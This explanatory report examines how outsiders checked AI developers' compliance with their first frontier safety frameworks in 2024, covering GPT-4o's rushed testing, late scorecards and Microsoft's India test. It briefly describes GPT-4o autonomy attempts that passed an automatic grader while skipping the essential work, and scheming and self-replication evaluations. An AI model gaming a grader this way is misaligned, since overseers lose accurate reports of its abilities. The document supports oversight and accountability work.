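# Outside attempts to check whether AI developers followed their first frontier safety frameworks

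## What the first frameworks promised and what outsiders could see

A frontier safety framework is a policy that an AI developer publishes about its own most capable models. It sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous, how staff will test for them, and what the company will do if a model has them. The policies cover large-scale dangers: biological and chemical weapons, serious cyberattacks, and models that run and copy themselves outside anyone's control. Anthropic (2023) published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came out that December, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. By December 2025, METR, the evaluation organisation that had introduced the idea, had twelve frameworks to compare in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

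The first frameworks were voluntary, and each company judged its own compliance. The staff who carry out a framework know whether the company is following it, but hardly anyone else does, and even the company's own board may not. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an information asymmetry. During 2024, journalists, researchers and watchdog groups tried to check compliance from outside, and how much they could learn depended heavily on the kind of promise they were checking.

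The frameworks have changed a lot since their first versions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) was at version 3.1 in April 2026, and OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. Anyone judging what a company did on a given date in 2024 needs the version in force on that date. For Anthropic, that means version 1.0 until 15 October 2024 and version 2.0 afterwards, according to the version list on its website (Anthropic, 2026).

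### How the three schemes worked

All three companies built their schemes around dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could contribute to severe harm. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the company must add stronger safeguards or stop. A score means little unless you know how hard the testers tried to bring out everything the model can do. This effort, called elicitation, can involve prompting, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. Weak elicitation lowers the score and makes the model look safer than it is. Anthropic said it was important to test with something close to its best techniques, since a malicious actor who stole the model might draw out the same abilities.

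Testers also have to choose which version of the model to test. Training takes weeks or months, and engineers save versions, called checkpoints, along the way. A checkpoint may differ from the model that customers eventually get.

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled loosely on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. In 2023 it placed its then-current model, Claude 2, at ASL-2, which required it to protect the model against opportunistic attackers, keep an acceptable-use policy and train the model to refuse harmful requests. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own. Anthropic promised that these safeguards would include security strong enough to make non-state attackers unlikely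 to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Anthropic defined the replication threshold with a formula. It listed five sample tasks, which it called placeholders, and wanted each to take a human expert two to eight hours. One was to build a fake copy of Anthropic's programming interface and use it to steal access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed half the tasks. The rule was cautious, because a model that succeeds on only one try in ten still has about a 65% chance of passing a given task (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). For biological weapons, Anthropic had no formula yet, only a verbal standard of help that "significantly enables catastrophic misuse".

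Anthropic promised evaluations "after every 4x jump in effective compute, including if this occurs mid-training", and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method halves the computation needed to reach a given result, the same amount of computation counts as twice as much effective compute.

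Anthropic paired the fourfold interval with a safety buffer. It aimed to have each test trigger while a model still needed about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. If a model narrowly misses the trigger, its effective compute can grow at most fourfold before the next test, which leaves it a factor of about 1.5 short of the danger point (6 ÷ 4). The buffer therefore depends on tests happening on schedule, but the finished model doesn't need a separate test if the last one was recent enough.

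OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It graded each as low, medium, high or critical. A model rated medium if it meaningfully helped existing experts create a known CBRN threat, and high if it did the same for anyone who had taken an introductory biology course. Staff would enter the grades on a scorecard, a table showing the risk in each category before and after safeguards.

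OpenAI said it would run its tests "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. It would also test checkpoints periodically during training. In a broader summary on its website, OpenAI promised to evaluate all its frontier models. It set no calendar interval for the tests and did not define effective compute. Under its release rule, only models "with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed". A parallel rule barred further development of a model whose score stayed above "high". Because the release rule applied to the model being released, OpenAI had less room than Anthropic to rely on tests of an earlier version.

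Google DeepMind called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defined them as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by the main routes the company's researchers had identified. It aimed to test its models "every 6x in effective compute" and for every three months of fine-tuning progress. These "early warning evaluations" were designed so that a model would pass them at least one such interval before reaching the critical level. If a model passed, the company would draw up a response plan. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would pause development or release, or add further protocols, such as more precise tests.

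Much of Google DeepMind's first framework was a statement of intent. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, called it exploratory and hoped to implement it fully by early 2025, so it is hard to say what the company was obliged to do for most of 2024. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* complained that the text used the word "aim" throughout but never used "commit".

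### Four kinds of duty

The companies used different terms, but they made four kinds of commitments: to publish something, to test by a certain time, to compare the results with a threshold, and to respond if a model had crossed it.

Promises to publish are easy to check, because anyone can look online to see whether the material is there. Anthropic promised model cards "for significant new models". A model card, which OpenAI calls a system card, is a developer's report on a model's testing and safeguards. Anthropic also promised to share evaluation results after release "where possible", sometimes with a delay, and to record changes to the RSP in the document before acting on them. But outsiders can't settle whether an exception applies, because Anthropic decided which models were "significant" and when publication was "possible".

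OpenAI described its scorecard as a section of its framework in which "we will indicate our current assessments" of the risk in each category. It did not explicitly promise to publish one for each model, but the framework was public, so readers had good reason to expect a public scorecard. The lack of one for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, became an early grievance. Google DeepMind did not promise in the first version of its framework to publish evaluation results, so withholding them would not have broken a commitment.

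Checking whether a company met a testing deadline, by contrast, requires records of when the training run reached each multiple of effective compute and when the evaluations took place. In 2024 both kinds of record were internal to the companies. Nobody can determine effective compute from a released model. Even knowing the raw computation used in training wouldn't be enough, because Anthropic tracked effective compute through the model's measured abilities, such as its prediction error on a fixed set of text, and Google DeepMind used scaling laws that combined model size, data, algorithms and computation. Even Anthropic's seemingly simpler three-month rule can't be checked without the date of the previous round of evaluations.

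Some people above the testers did get reports. At Anthropic, a designated Responsible Scaling Officer had to report quarterly on implementation, "explicitly noting any deficiencies", to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps to choose the board. At OpenAI, the team that ran the evaluations had to report monthly to the leadership, the board and an internal Safety Advisory Group. Neither company's reports went to the public. A breach is also easier to prove than adherence. One leaked email with a date in it could show that a test was late, but a checker would need the complete log to show that no test was late.

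A result is hard to compare with a threshold if either is uncertain. When the threshold is a number, such as Anthropic's half of the tasks, readers can check a published score against it. But the score depends on elicitation and grading, and the evidence for those is in the test transcripts, which the company keeps. If the threshold is a phrase such as OpenAI's "meaningfully improved assistance", two people with all the transcripts could disagree in good faith about whether a model had met it. OpenAI left that decision to its leadership, though the board could overrule them.

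All three companies sometimes let outside evaluators test a model before release. In *The current state of RSPs*, a comparison published in November 2024, Stein-Perlman reported that these evaluators mostly lacked the depth of access needed for a good evaluation and had no advance permission to publish their findings. Some ran out of time before the release. OpenAI had also promised independent audits of its scorecard evaluations, at whatever interval its own advisory group chose, but as far as Stein-Perlman could tell, none had happened yet.

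Outsiders can partly check whether a company meets its duty to respond. If its scorecard rated a model "high" after safeguards and the company sold it anyway, the breach would be public. Users can also test whether a released model refuses dangerous requests. But outsiders can't see the more disruptive responses, such as a pause in training, which would look like an ordinary quiet month. Under Anthropic's version 1.0, if a model triggered an evaluation before the next level's security was ready, the company had to pause training and find out whether the alarm was false. If it was, staff had to write new evaluations and update the policy before resuming training. If the model was close to the next level, training had to wait for the security measures. If it had already passed that level, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them.

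Homewood and colleagues divide the information a reviewer could use into structural (public documents and organisation charts), procedural (internal reports and system documentation), operational (staff interviews and outside inquiries) and technical (codebases and monitoring systems). In 2024 outsiders had the structural information that was public, plus whatever employees told reporters. That is enough to check whether a developer published what it promised to, but checking whether it met a testing deadline requires procedural or technical information.

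### An invented release

Suppose a developer called Northlight has a new model, Heron, and a framework much like Anthropic's. Northlight promises to publish a system card on the day of every release, and to run a round of tests after each fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months. The threshold, set with a sixfold buffer, is five passes out of ten tasks. If a model meets it, Northlight must stop training until stronger security is in place.

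| Date | Inside Northlight | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Staff finish testing the previous model, which falls just short of the threshold | Nothing |
| 2 March | Heron's training run reaches four times the previous model's effective compute, so a test is due | Nothing |
| 20 March | Testing starts, on a checkpoint that has reached five times | Nothing |
| 28 March | The checkpoint passes four tasks out of ten. On another, its tools crashed and staff marked a failure. Training continues | Nothing |
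| 15 May | Northlight releases Heron; the system card isn't finished | The model, a blog post stating that it is "below threshold", and no card |
| 20 June | Northlight publishes the card | A score of four out of ten, with no test dates and no mention of the crash |

Anyone could have noticed the missing card on 15 May and proved the breach with a saved copy of the page. That breach lasted 36 days. The test was also a breach, because it was 18 days late, but nothing in the public record shows this. Even if the card included the test dates, a reader would still need to know when the run passed the fourfold mark. A reader who knew only the dates of the two rounds would conclude that Northlight had complied, because it met its three-month deadline of 10 April. Outsiders normally learn about this kind of lateness from an employee or from the company itself. Anthropic, for example, disclosed in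 October 2024 that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late.

The card gives a result of four against a threshold of five, so Northlight seems to have compared the two correctly. But if the crashed task would have succeeded on a rerun, Heron met the threshold in March and Northlight was required to halt but didn't. An outsider wouldn't notice the missed halt, having no reason to think one was due. Anthropic had this sort of mistake in mind when it wrote into version 1.0 that a person should read the transcripts and summarise why the model failed, to catch failures that were the testers' fault.

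The public can prove Northlight's paperwork lapse but not the lapse that might matter most for safety, which left no public trace. A tally of proven breaches across real companies would also overrepresent paperwork lapses. It would be biased against whichever company had promised to publish the most, because critics could check more of its promises.

### Adherence, adequacy and safety

Northlight's late test broke its policy but probably did not endanger anyone by itself, because the checkpoint, at five times the earlier effective compute, was still inside the sixfold buffer. People arguing about the frameworks often conflate whether a company followed its policy, whether the policy was adequate, and whether the model was safe.

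Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks a company against its own framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company carries it out are good enough for the risks. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) make a similar distinction in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. Under "effectiveness" they assess whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company adhered to it, and under "adherence" whether the company will. They add a third heading, "assurance", for whether third parties can vouch for either. If a framework earned an A for effectiveness but an F for assurance, the public would not know whether the company was following it.

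Much of the criticism of the first frameworks was about whether they were adequate. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was glad the document existed but thought the critical thresholds were too high. Stein-Perlman also called OpenAI's thresholds very high, and objected that Google DeepMind had not tied its safeguards to its capability levels. If they were right, a company could have kept every promise and still released something dangerous. These criticisms are not evidence that a company broke its commitments, but having a framework with all the expected components doesn't prove much in a company's favor either. Under the scoring method in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a company gets credit for having capability thresholds even if it has set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. To judge quality, a scorer would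 need internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work.

A model's safety is a separate question from how good its developer's policy is and whether the developer follows it. A model too weak to help a would-be poisoner is safe under any policy, including one its developer ignores. A company might also follow a sensible policy fully and still release a dangerous model because its tests missed an ability. Anthropic conceded in version 1.0 of its policy that it was "not currently possible to truly upper-bound the capabilities" of such models. A low score reflects what the testers managed to bring out, and more skilled or patient testers may get further.

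Stein-Perlman describes a standard that connects adequacy with what outsiders can see, the "LeCun test", named after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who doubts that advanced AI poses such dangers. In the test, another developer adopts the framework as binding and puts someone in charge who thinks the safety worries are mostly nonsense. A well-written framework should still make the developer behave safely, or at least ensure that it fails "in a very visible and accountable way". Stein-Perlman thought nobody yet knew how to write one that passed without being extremely conservative. Northlight's framework wouldn't pass, because a sceptic could delay the tests by months and leave the crashed task counted as a failure. As long as the system card came out on the day of release, outsiders would have no evidence that anything was wrong.

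## The one-week test of GPT-4o

OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework came in May 2024, when it launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound. OpenAI published no scorecard at the time, so outsiders had no results to check, and what they learned about the testing that summer came from people inside the company. In July, the Washington Post cited three people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. They said the safety team was under pressure to rush through a new set of tests so that OpenAI could meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen.

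### The employees' account and OpenAI's

OpenAI invited employees to a launch party at one of its San Francisco offices before anyone had started testing GPT-4o, according to the Post. The testers then fitted the evaluations into a single week, although employees complained. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three sources said. Staff did not think the model was dangerous, and they expected it to pass, but many were dismayed that the company seemed to treat its new safety procedure as an afterthought.

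OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. Held added that OpenAI had tested the model extensively, internally and externally, and had initially withheld some multimedia features to continue its safety work. A member of the preparedness team, who also asked for anonymity, confirmed that the evaluations took place in one week. This person said that a week was enough to complete them, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed".

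The team member had expected the problem, and in April he and the company's leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, agreed on a fallback plan. If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier, already-tested version of GPT-4o. A few weeks before the launch date, the team began dry runs so that it could start as soon as the model arrived. It arranged for human evaluators in different cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which receives the scorecard and advises the leadership, to expect little time to analyse the results. Afterwards, he said, the team's reaction was "Let's not do it again", and Held said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future.

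The two sides largely agree about what happened. Both say the tests took place within a single week, and the team member volunteered that the advisers had limited time. They disagree about whether that week of testing was good enough, and a reader who has seen neither the test plan nor the transcripts can't tell who is right.

The fallback plan makes the party look less damning. OpenAI meant to launch GPT-4o on the chosen date whatever the tests found, and had arranged to swap in another version if necessary, so an early invitation doesn't prove that its leaders would have ignored a bad result. But the swap depended on the testers finding a problem within the week and the advisers recognising it in the time left.

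The squeezed week was probably only the final round of testing. In its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), published in August, almost three months after the launch, OpenAI stated that it ran evaluations throughout training and development, with "a final sweep before model launch". More than 100 outside testers also tested successive versions of the model between early March and late June, focusing on its voice features. Results from earlier versions are evidence about the last one only to the extent that it resembled them, which is what a final sweep is meant to check.

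### Whether a rushed test broke the framework

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI committed to how often it would test, but it set no minimum length for a round of tests or for the Safety Advisory Group's review. Under the framework's text, neither a one-week test nor a hurried review was a breach.

A rushed test could still have led to a breach in other ways. OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models trained for the misuse in question, to approximate the worst case. Skipping that step to save time would have broken the promise. OpenAI reported in the system card that for the biology tests it had trained a research-only version of GPT-4o that would answer dangerous questions without refusing, so it did this work at some point for at least one category. But the card doesn't date the individual tests, so readers can't tell whether the results from that version arrived before or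 after the launch.

Haste could also have led OpenAI to break its release rule, which set the limit at "medium" risk after safeguards. If the testers had run out of time and missed an ability in the "high" band, OpenAI would have released a model that its own rule barred, while believing that it had complied. None of the three sources in the Post alleged this. They complained about how the company had treated the process, and a company can be careless with a process without breaking its written rules.

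The shortness of a test matters less when the model is far from the threshold for a higher risk level, as GPT-4o was in some categories. Testers gave it tasks involved in copying itself and operating independently, and in 100 attempts it never completed one from end to end. If its true success rate had been 3 percent, the chance of 100 straight failures would have been about 5 percent (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In hacking competitions, with ten attempts at each task, it solved 19 percent of the high-school problems, none of the college ones and 1 percent of the professional ones. Better prompting and tools might have raised these figures, but another week of testing would probably not have raised the model's rating by a whole risk level.

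Reading through a model's attempts is also slow work, and a team with only a week can easily cut it. A few of GPT-4o's attempts at the independence tasks passed the automatic grader, and people found only by reading them that the model had skipped the essential part. In one case it had set up a server with the right interface but never used the language model that the server was supposed to run. Reading lowered the score here, but it can also raise one if it shows that a failure was the testers' fault, like the crashed tool in the invented Northlight case.

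OpenAI brought in METR and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, only after it had released the text version. METR ran the model on 77 long tasks. Apollo tested whether it could scheme against its developers and judged that unlikely. These results are reassuring about the model, but they came too late to influence the decision to launch.

The lack of a minimum testing time is better seen as a weakness in the framework than as an excuse for OpenAI. If a rule requires testing but not enough time for it, the thoroughness of the tests depends on the release schedule. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, had raised this risk in June, about a month before the Post's report. He called the framework "well-drafted and thorough" but warned that the teams carrying it out might have little recourse if the company gave them too little time.

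### The persuasion rating

GPT-4o came close to a rating threshold only in persuasion, so that was the category where a hurried test was most likely to produce the wrong rating. The Safety Advisory Group recommended rating the model "borderline medium" for persuasion before safeguards and "low" for everything else. Under the framework, a model's overall rating is its highest category rating, so GPT-4o was rated medium risk and OpenAI could release it.

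The text rating came from an experiment on political opinions. OpenAI had people read articles written by GPT-4o or talk with a chatbot based on it, and compared the change in their views with the effect of articles by professional human writers. Overall, the AI material was no more persuasive than the human material, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI had set its thresholds before the study, which guards against adjusting them to fit the results. By those thresholds, the text version "marginally" crossed from low into medium.

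GPT-4o's three out of twelve is hard to interpret because OpenAI didn't explain in the card what it counted as doing better or print the thresholds. If it counted any lead, however small, two equally persuasive sources would each come out ahead about six times, so three would be a poor result for GPT-4o. If it counted only leads that would arise by luck one time in twenty, luck alone would produce three or more out of twelve only about 2 percent of the time, assuming the comparisons were independent.

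The voice version got a "low" rating. In a study of more than 3,800 people, AI audio clips shifted opinions 78 percent as much as human clips did, and conversations with the AI 65 percent as much as conversations with a person. OpenAI surveyed the participants again a week later and found that little of the effect remained. With that follow-up, the study could not have fit within the one-week round of testing. This was not improper, because OpenAI had not yet released the voice features in May. But the August card therefore includes results that the leadership did not have at the text launch, and readers cannot separate them from the results it did have.

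In late September 2024 the Wall Street Journal covered the subject again. Employees complained of rushed launches and inadequate safety testing, according to *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart*, Slashdot's short summary of the Journal's story. A more specific allegation, usually traced to the same story, is that an analysis finished after the launch put GPT-4o above one of OpenAI's internal standards for persuasion. This is unconfirmed, and its significance would depend on which standard the sources meant.

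| If the standard was | What it required, roughly | What the later analysis would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The line between low and medium | Text about as persuasive as an ordinary human-written article | It agrees with the published rating, and OpenAI was allowed to release the model |
| The line between medium and high | Text about as persuasive as strong material from a country's top advertising agencies or political groups | OpenAI released a model that its rule barred, and the published rating was wrong |
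| Some target outside the framework | Unknown | The framework doesn't settle whether anything went wrong |

The low-to-medium reading fits the evidence best. OpenAI had announced in August that GPT-4o's text crossed from "low" to "medium", and its published results, which showed no overall advantage over professional writers, do not suggest a higher rating. The allegation is still awkward for the company on this reading, because it would mean that the leaders approved the launch on a rating of "low" and learned only afterwards that the correct rating was "medium". That mistake would not have changed what they were allowed to do, but mistaking "high" for "medium" would have. The mistake would also undercut the claim that a week had been enough.

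### The 2025 reports

Complaints continued after Held promised more time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, after previously giving them months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation is a reasonable answer for some of the tests, since a company with enough computers can run a thousand hacking attempts at once and have the scores the same day. But the persuasion studies and the biology tests on GPT-4o needed human participants, and more computers don't speed up persuasion or shorten the wait for a follow-up survey. A figure in days is also ambiguous in the same way as the original "one week", since it may cover only the last version of a model that testers had been examining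 for some time. Even so, the 2025 report is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's position a year earlier, because Held had promised more time for testing and OpenAI was now defending less.

### Microsoft's test in India

A month before the Post's story, the New York Times published another account that relied on insiders. Unlike the Post's main source, the Times's was named. He was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024. In the Times report, which the NZ Herald also carried, Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4.

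The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft did not get the board's approval for the test. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling the product out more widely.

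Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied this, telling the Times that the Indian tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it.

An outsider could have partly checked this in 2024. Fortune (2023) had found that users in India seemed to have encountered Bing's erratic chatbot, which called itself Sydney, months before it became notorious in the United States. One of them had posted its replies on Microsoft's own forum in November 2022. A test had clearly taken place, but a chatbot's replies don't show which model produced them or who approved it. Microsoft had told Semafor in 2023 that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 "based on earlier models". That was true as far as anyone could tell, but it didn't specify what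 Microsoft was testing by late 2022.

Shaw's mention of a predecessor board also seemed inconsistent with Microsoft's published policies, in which Microsoft wrote that it and OpenAI had established the joint board's processes in 2021 and had used them for several models, including GPT-4. By that account, a review procedure was already in place when the Indian test began.

Sceptics gave the story little weight, as it rested on a second-hand report and had been flatly denied. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) treated it as Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the Times article, noted Microsoft's denial, and found the charges thin. But it allowed that confidentiality agreements might explain why the former employees said so little.

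Microsoft later changed its answer. It has confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, says the confirmation followed a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026, but it quotes no statement from Microsoft, so the timing and exact scope of the admission are less certain than the reversal. The New Yorker had found that OpenAI advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance.

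The episode also shows that a company's own board may know little about such lapses. Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the unapproved test, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. One director, Tasha McCauley, heard about the test informally after a board meeting. Altman had also told the directors that the joint safety body had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, but another director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one.

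Microsoft bypassed a rule of the older joint review. No frontier safety frameworks existed in 2022, so none of this breached one. The case matters here as a test of insider evidence because it is one of the few in which a company denied an account and later conceded its central point.

### What anonymous testimony can establish

The system card gives GPT-4o's scores but doesn't mention the party, the complaints, the fallback plan or the warning to the advisers that their time would be short. Companies rarely publish facts like these, and some, such as pressure from above, may never be written down, so only someone who was there can describe them. Witnesses can also help establish the order of events, which matters when the question is whether a test came before a decision.

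Anonymous sourcing also has clear weaknesses. Readers can't tell what job a source held, what that person saw directly, or whether the source has a grievance. Three sources may amount to one observation if two of them heard the story from the third. An employee who says the company "failed at the process" may mean that it broke a rule or that the week was miserable, and nobody outside can ask which. People unhappy with a company are also more likely to call a reporter than people who thought the testing went well.

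Kokotajlo gave his name and was prepared to give up equity worth about $1.7 million to remain free to criticise OpenAI. That is good evidence that he was sincere, but he was repeating what others had told him about the missing approval, so his name helps less than one might expect. The Post's sources were anonymous, but their account was the better supported of the two in 2024 because OpenAI's representative confirmed the main facts while defending the company, and an admission that hurts the side making it deserves a lot of weight. Denials deserve less weight than Microsoft's received, particularly when the company alone holds the records that would settle the matter. The persuasion allegation is supported by neither a named witness nor an admission, and it is too vague about the standard for anyone to refute.

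People with this sort of knowledge had reasons to keep quiet. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, which thezvi reprinted in full in *OpenAI #8*, asking AI companies not to punish staff who raise concerns about risk. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal conduct, and breaking a voluntary framework was not illegal. An employee who saw OpenAI miss one of its own commitments could complain to OpenAI or risk going to the press.

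Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, thought the letter was a serious error. The signatories wanted protection even for staff who disclosed confidential information after other channels had failed, and Achiam argued that such disclosures could be dangerous. He also expected product teams to stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if they thought those colleagues might talk about the launch afterwards. If he was right, each leak would leave fewer people able to notice the next hurried test. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that product staff there had sought out her ethical concerns about launches, knowing that she might delay one, because they trusted her to be reasonable. However, she was describing objections raised inside the company, while Achiam was warning about disclosures outside it.

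## Promised documents that came late or did not appear

OpenAI had committed to a scorecard showing the risk level in each category, and it released the one for GPT-4o on 8 August 2024, 87 days after the model's launch. Anyone could check online whether the scorecard was missing, whereas the complaints about GPT-4o's one-week test came from people inside OpenAI.

### The GPT-4o scorecard

In its December 2023 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it would "maintain a dynamic (i.e., frequently updated) Scorecard", but the framework contained only a template with made-up ratings. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet launched the real scorecard. OpenAI still had not launched it when GPT-4o came out in May 2024.

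OpenAI also planned to describe its tests in the scorecard, and wrote in the framework that it was leaving "specific details on evaluations" to that section. The template had sample entries, such as a test of whether the model could write a phishing email good enough to get employees' login details, with an X in place of each percentage. So when OpenAI announced at GPT-4o's launch that it had evaluated the model according to its framework, readers could not look up which tests it had run.

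When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it said only that the model "does not score above Medium risk in any of these categories". That statement fits 16 sets of ratings, since each of the four categories could be low or medium. Zach Stein-Perlman, who was tracking AI companies' safety commitments, suspected that OpenAI chose this wording because it hadn't decided between low and medium in some categories.

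Stein-Perlman compared three archived copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o page and found that a section headed "Risk Scorecard" had appeared near the bottom in late July.

| Date of the copy | What OpenAI's page contained |
|---|---|
| 13 May | The launch text, with no category above medium |
| 24 July | Much the same text |
| 26 July | A new "Risk Scorecard" section, labelled "Updated May 8, 2024", which rated GPT-4o medium overall, both before and after safeguards |

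The new section had no ratings by category. A rating of "medium overall" meant only that at least one category was medium. That ruled out only one of the 16 possible combinations of ratings, the one in which every category was low.

Archived copies of the page show that OpenAI added the section between 24 and 26 July. An archive records a page only when it captures it, so OpenAI could in theory have posted the section in June and removed it before 24 July, but there is no sign of that. The date on the label, 8 May, cannot be when the section went up, because it is five days before the launch.

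The copies don't show when OpenAI decided on the rating. The company may have settled on "medium" on 8 May and published the result eleven weeks later under its original date. This is plausible because the release rule required a rating before the launch on 13 May, and the hurried final tests probably took place around then. Someone may also have picked the date afterwards or made a mistake. A dated report to the Safety Advisory Group would settle the question, but OpenAI has not published one. The evidence therefore supports a complaint about a misleading label, but it falls well short of showing that OpenAI invented a rating in July and backdated it.

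Stein-Perlman published the comparison at the start of August. The main objection was that OpenAI was taking credit for having implemented its framework while ignoring the part it had not carried out. Stein-Perlman wrote that the delay would probably have been fine if OpenAI had said it was behind schedule and explained its plan.

Five days later OpenAI published the full system card, with ratings of medium for persuasion and low for the other three categories. The advisory group had recommended these ratings for the model before safeguards, but readers could now work out the ratings after safeguards too. The three low ratings could not go any lower, and persuasion must have stayed at medium because OpenAI had said in July that the overall rating was medium even with safeguards in place.

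Stein-Perlman promptly updated the complaint to thank OpenAI and accept that this was the promised scorecard, though it gave little detail about the tests. It lacked the template's row for "unknown unknowns", meaning dangers outside the four categories, but Stein-Perlman had never thought that row made sense. More importantly, the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats had become "Biological Threats". OpenAI described only biological tests under that heading, so the low rating is not evidence about the other three kinds of weapon.

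### Whether OpenAI had a deadline

OpenAI did not tie the scorecard to a model's release anywhere in its framework. It promised "frequent" and "regular" updates, but set an interval only for its internal reports. It also promised to make its reports and decisions visible to the board and within the company, and did not mention the public there. The scorecard was supposed to show "current" risk, which could mean a single table for the whole company that would not need to change if a new model left every rating the same.

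These arguments explain why there was no fixed date but not why there was no scorecard, since OpenAI can't have been maintaining one that did not exist. If the scorecard was a single table for the whole company, it was due even before GPT-4o, because OpenAI was already selling GPT-4. On a summary page that thezvi quoted at the time, OpenAI had also promised in December 2023 to "continually update" scorecards for its models.

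OpenAI needed ratings for GPT-4o's text model before it could apply its own release rule, and it could have published those four ratings in a single line when the model launched in May. A full system card takes time to prepare, and most of GPT-4o's is about the voice features rather than the text model.

In 2023, OpenAI and other companies had made a broader promise to the White House to publish reports on all significant new public models, including the results of dangerous-capability tests where they could responsibly disclose them. OpenAI cited these commitments in the GPT-4o card. They strengthen the case that OpenAI had to publish something, but they don't set a date either.

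OpenAI broke its promise to maintain a scorecard, because it didn't have one for almost eight months after adopting the framework. The GPT-4o scorecard was less clearly late. It came 87 days after the model's launch, and readers would reasonably have expected the ratings at launch, but OpenAI had not committed to publishing them then.

### Anthropic's list of security measures

In version 1.0 of its policy, published in 2023, Anthropic outlined the security that ASL-3 would require, including tight limits on access to model weights, sweeps of its premises for intruders, and honeypots, which are decoys that expose an attacker who touches them. It based this outline on a forthcoming report about securing model weights from RAND, an American research institute. Anthropic promised to add a more comprehensive list of its "implemented ASL-3 security measures" once RAND had published the report.

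RAND published the report in late May 2024. In October, when Anthropic replaced version 1.0, Stein-Perlman pointed out that the list had never appeared.

Anthropic had presented its outline as a preview based on RAND's unfinished work, and the natural reading is that it would fill in the details soon after the work was finished. On that reading, the promised list was late, because Anthropic did not publish it in the four and a half months it had to do so under version 1.0. Anthropic could have answered that the list was not yet due, since it had promised the list "following" RAND's report without setting a deadline. An honest list might also have been short, because Anthropic had promised to list measures it had implemented, and in mid-2024 none of its models required ASL-3 security.

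On 15 October 2024, Anthropic instead published "non-binding descriptions of our future ASL-3 safeguard plans". The security part has 17 headings and is more concrete than the 2023 outline. Anthropic planned to use fake model weights as honeypots, require more than one person to authorise access to the real ones, and let only approved software run on staff computers. It said it kept the descriptions general to avoid helping attackers.

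The content is close to what Anthropic promised in 2023, but the company had promised to report what it had done, and these were plans it was free to change. Anthropic added that many of the measures were already in place but did not say which, so an outsider still couldn't tell how much of ASL-3 security existed.

Version 2.0 of the policy took effect the same day and ended the promise in practice. Its ASL-3 security standard names the kinds of attacker Anthropic must be able to keep out and sets criteria for showing that it can, such as threat modeling and audits, but it has no list of measures to be filled in later. Anthropic now promised only in general terms to publish "key materials related to the evaluation and deployment of our models", without sensitive details. A company can revise a voluntary policy, but doing so doesn't fulfill the earlier promise. Anthropic also published an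 account that day of where it had fallen short of version 1.0, which did not mention the missing list.

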